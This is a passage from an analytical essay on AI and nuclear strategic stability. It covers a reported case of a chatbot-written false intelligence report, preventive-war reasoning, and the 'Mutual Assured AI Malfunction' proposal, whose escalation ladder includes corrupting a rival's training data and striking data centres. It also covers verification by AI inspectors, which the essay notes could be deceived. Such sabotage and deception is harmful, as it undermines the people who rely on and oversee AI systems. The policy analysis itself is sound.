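Shanahan warns that AI in and around nuclear command and control may create false confidence in the information leaders rely on. An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how this can happen, although it did not involve a decision about nuclear weapons. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, a CNN story (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), describes an intelligence report that circulated in the American military during the war with Iran. According to that report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts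 for a nuclear weapons programme.

The military prepared to intercept the ship. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026) cites CNN's sources as saying that armed personnel were getting ready to board it and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely and found that an analyst had produced it with an AI chatbot.

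The analyst, who worked for Special Operations Command, had asked the chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product.

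One anonymous source told CNN that the report "almost started a war", but that is one person's opinion, and boarding a cargo ship would not necessarily have led to fighting. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Still, the error got a long way before anyone caught it, probably partly because the finished report looked like any other. Another source said such errors had happened before in the intelligence agencies.

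Officials caught this mistake by checking one report about one ship. An AI-written target list for a disarming strike might contain hundreds of launchers, and nobody could check most of them in person. Competition also makes it harder to insist on such checks. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's story, in which officials argue that the United States must not fall behind in adopting AI, in case it one day has to fight China.

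### What Chinese and Russian officials say

China and Russia have complained about threats to their deterrents since before the current AI race, mostly about missile defence and accurate conventional weapons. *The Science of Military Strategy*, a 2013 book from China's Academy of Military Science, warned that the United States might use long-range conventional weapons against China's nuclear missiles. It also suggested that China could launch its own missiles after confirming that a nuclear attack was on its way. China has since built many of the silos and satellites it would need to do that.

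In May 2025 the Chinese and Russian governments called Golden Dome deeply destabilizing in a joint statement on strategic stability. They complained that the United States was ignoring the connection between offensive and defensive weapons. They also objected to US plans to destroy missiles before launch, which President Trump's order on missile defence does call for. Their complaint has a sound basis, because even a modest defence would be much more useful after a first strike.

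President Putin told Russian students in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, and that he did not want anyone to have a monopoly. The next year he unveiled the Burevestnik and Poseidon, and presented Russia's new weapons as an answer to American missile defence. In December 2022 he said Russia might consider adopting what he described as an American idea, a preemptive strike to disarm an opponent.

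The Chinese arms-control scholar Li Bin has written that Chinese strategists often draw on a lesson from their country's history, that lagging behind leaves a country open to attack. A rival's lead in AI would almost certainly worry people who think this way. In 2017 the Russian specialists Alexey Arbatov, Vladimir Dvorkin and Petr Topychkanov described how seriously Russian planners took the threat of a disarming conventional strike, though the three specialists doubted that such a strike was practical.

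Governments also use foreign threats to justify weapons they want for other reasons, so these statements prove little on their own. Spending is better evidence, because neither China's desert silos nor Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile would make much sense if the government building it were confident that its existing weapons would get through.

### Preventive attack

A state may also attack to stop its rival from becoming stronger, which strategists call preventive war. Pruet and colleagues find this temptation much stronger if AI improves abruptly than if it improves gradually. They add that a state is less likely to act preemptively if it believes it has time to respond to a disruption.

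Suppose the rival values its present position at 50. Sabotaging the leader's AI would have an even chance of preserving that position, but would set the rival back by 5 whether or not it worked. If AI improves gradually, the rival expects its position to slip to 45 without sabotage. Sabotage would then be worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 45 − 5 = 42.5, which is less than 45, so the rival does better by waiting.

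If the rival expects a sudden breakthrough that would leave it disarmed, waiting is worth only 10 to it, while sabotage is worth 25. If it valued a nuclear war at −100, sabotage would still be worthwhile as long as the risk of it leading to such a war was below 12 per cent. A nuclear attack on the leader would still make no sense, because the leader could retaliate.

People have previously considered attacking rivals to stop them from growing more powerful. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack happened. States that have bombed nuclear programmes have attacked countries without nuclear weapons, as Israel did when it destroyed an Iraqi reactor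 in 1981.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that a state would go to war over a nuclear-armed rival's AI, and this history supports their view. They think war would be more likely if the rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. They also warn that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war, because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

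### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They distinguish "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it can defeat that deterrence too. They argue that no major power would let another get close to a strategic monopoly.

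They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival making a bid for dominance could respond in steps:

1. Spy on the project to learn what it is doing.
2. Sabotage it covertly, for instance by corrupting the training data or making chips fail more often.
3. Attack it openly with cyberweapons, for instance by disabling the cooling system or a nearby power plant.
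4. Strike the data centres or power plants with missiles.
5. Threaten targets unrelated to AI.

If every state expected this, none would start. Hendrycks and colleagues think that AI superpowers are already in this situation, whether or not they have recognized it. They use this argument to oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, because satellites could easily see its main site and China would not wait for it to succeed.

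Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney dispute the idea in a 2025 essay, "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". One difficulty is knowing when to act. A state retaliates against a nuclear attack after it has unmistakably happened, but it must sabotage a rival's AI on the basis of a prediction. Governments have not agreed on any sign that a project has become a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer that spying on AI companies is easy. They write that one unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program would be enough to spy on most of these companies. They also think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Spies and inspectors could probably learn that a company was training a larger model, but they would find it much harder to judge whether the model could help find submarines, especially if its developers did not know yet.

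It is also unclear whether sabotage would do enough damage. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks could reliably eliminate a rival's programme. If each attack delayed the leader by three months, a state nine months behind would need three successful attacks just to catch up, and the leader would improve its security after each one. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that a state could use missiles instead, because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic ones. Building data centres deep underground would take three to five times as long, raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and still not keep out hackers or disloyal employees.

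However, the threat becomes less believable with each step of escalation. A country that fired missiles at an American data centre would have to accept the risk of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree on what each step means, to build more cyberweapons so that they don't need missiles, and to place data centres far from cities. These measures would reduce the damage. But a power plant that supplies a data centre may also supply military bases, so striking it could look like the start of a larger attack.

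States therefore seem more likely to attempt sabotage than to achieve stable deterrence through it. A democratic coalition that sought the ability to disarm China would have to plan for repeated attacks on its AI companies, and its citizens would have to live with the risk that one of those attacks led to war.

### Whether clear dominance could be peaceful

Supporters of a democratic lead can answer that most of these dangers come from a close race and would end with a large, obvious lead. Aschenbrenner's hope of using a long lead to make AI safe is a version of this argument, and Amodei's "eternal 1991" also depends on an advantage so large that others stop trying to compete.

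This has respectable theoretical support. Fearon argued in 1995 that rational states may fight because they disagree about who would win. If everyone can see that one side would win easily, the weaker side has good reason to settle. Similarly, the political scientist William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the world after the Cold War was peaceful because no state could hope to challenge the United States. The American nuclear monopoly is also encouraging, since the United States did not use it to attack the Soviet Union.

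But Fearon's article also explained why two states might fight even if they agreed completely about their relative strength. A state that is getting stronger may promise not to exploit its future power, but nothing forces it to keep the promise once it has that power. The weaker side may therefore prefer to act while it still can. In the earlier example, the rival turns to sabotage because it expects a position worth 10 after the breakthrough. If the leader could guarantee the rival a position worth at least 40, sabotage would no longer be worthwhile, even if it carried no risk of war.

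The rival may reasonably doubt any such guarantee. If it keeps its full 50 when the leader honours its promise and only 10 when it doesn't, it would have to be at least 75 per cent sure that the promise would hold. That is a lot of trust for Beijing to place in every future American president, since one administration's promise does not bind the next and the ability to disarm China might last for decades. Amodei himself warns that democratic governments could misuse powerful AI.

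In the 1990s, Russia could accept American dominance without trusting the United States with its survival, because it could still retaliate. A lead that removed that ability would require much more trust than the United States has ever received from a major rival, so the peace of the 1990s does not show that peace would hold under such a lead.

Complete dominance might well be peaceful, because the rival could no longer resist. The danger is greatest while one side is approaching dominance but has not yet reached it. A very fast breakthrough would shorten that period, but such an abrupt change would also give the rival the strongest reason to attack if it saw the breakthrough coming.

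### Assurances a leader could offer

A leader that does not want to frighten its rivals could limit what it does with its AI and let them check that it is keeping to those limits. The two sides might agree, for instance, not to use AI to track each other's submarines or break into each other's nuclear command systems. Such a promise would be very hard to verify, because the software that finds Chinese mobile launchers in radar images might closely resemble software that finds tanks or fishing boats, and a government could run it in almost any data centre.

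Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI for the inspections, an idea they call speculative. An AI inspector could examine a company's code on site and report only whether the company was keeping to the agreement, without revealing its secrets. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, and a government far ahead in AI might be able to deceive an inspector its rival had built. Such inspections would work better for monitoring large, visible activities, such as training a new model on hundreds of thousands of chips, than for monitoring how the military uses a model afterwards.

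Limits on missile defence would be easier to verify, and they have a precedent. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, later reduced to one, with up to 100 interceptors per site. It also banned interceptors in space. Each side could check the other's compliance by satellite because the radars and launchers were large and hard to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the treaty as an example of states deliberately staying vulnerable to each other. They propose a similar understanding that states would not fortify their data centres against sabotage.

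A limit on orbital interceptors would be particularly useful today, and other countries could check it by counting the satellites. If the United States agreed to keep only enough interceptors to stop a few North Korean missiles, China would know that most of the missiles it launched would get through. But the United States would have to give up a defence that many Americans want. It could also abandon the limit quickly, as it did when it withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002. China would still have some warning, because building and launching thousands of satellites would take years.

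The leader could also promise to leave its rivals' deterrents alone. It could stop following their missile submarines, agree to keep its attack submarines out of certain waters, and say openly that it accepts their ability to retaliate. American administrations have avoided saying this formally about China. Saying so would be easy and might reassure some Chinese officials, but a later president could take it back. Keeping submarines out of agreed waters would be more convincing, because China or Russia could use its own sensors to look for violations. A promise not to hack their command systems would be much less convincing, since a successful intrusion would go unnoticed.

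Sharing the benefits of AI would give a rival less reason to race. The AGI model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* represents this as a guaranteed share of the prize for the loser. With D at 100, I at 1 and even odds that the AI is safe, the loser would need about 49.5 per cent of the prize before states stopped racing at an expected loss. That is far more than anything Amodei offered in 2024. Money would also do little to reassure a government whose main fear is losing its deterrent.

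The most reliable assurances are those that would still protect the rival if the leader changed its mind. If China had quieter submarines, more mobile launchers and command links that could survive an attack, its security would depend much less on American promises. The United States can't give China these things, but it can avoid treating every such improvement as preparation for aggression. It could also choose not to build the sensors and interceptors that would counter them. This would mean giving up the chance to disarm China, which is a real sacrifice only for those who wanted to disarm it or threaten to.
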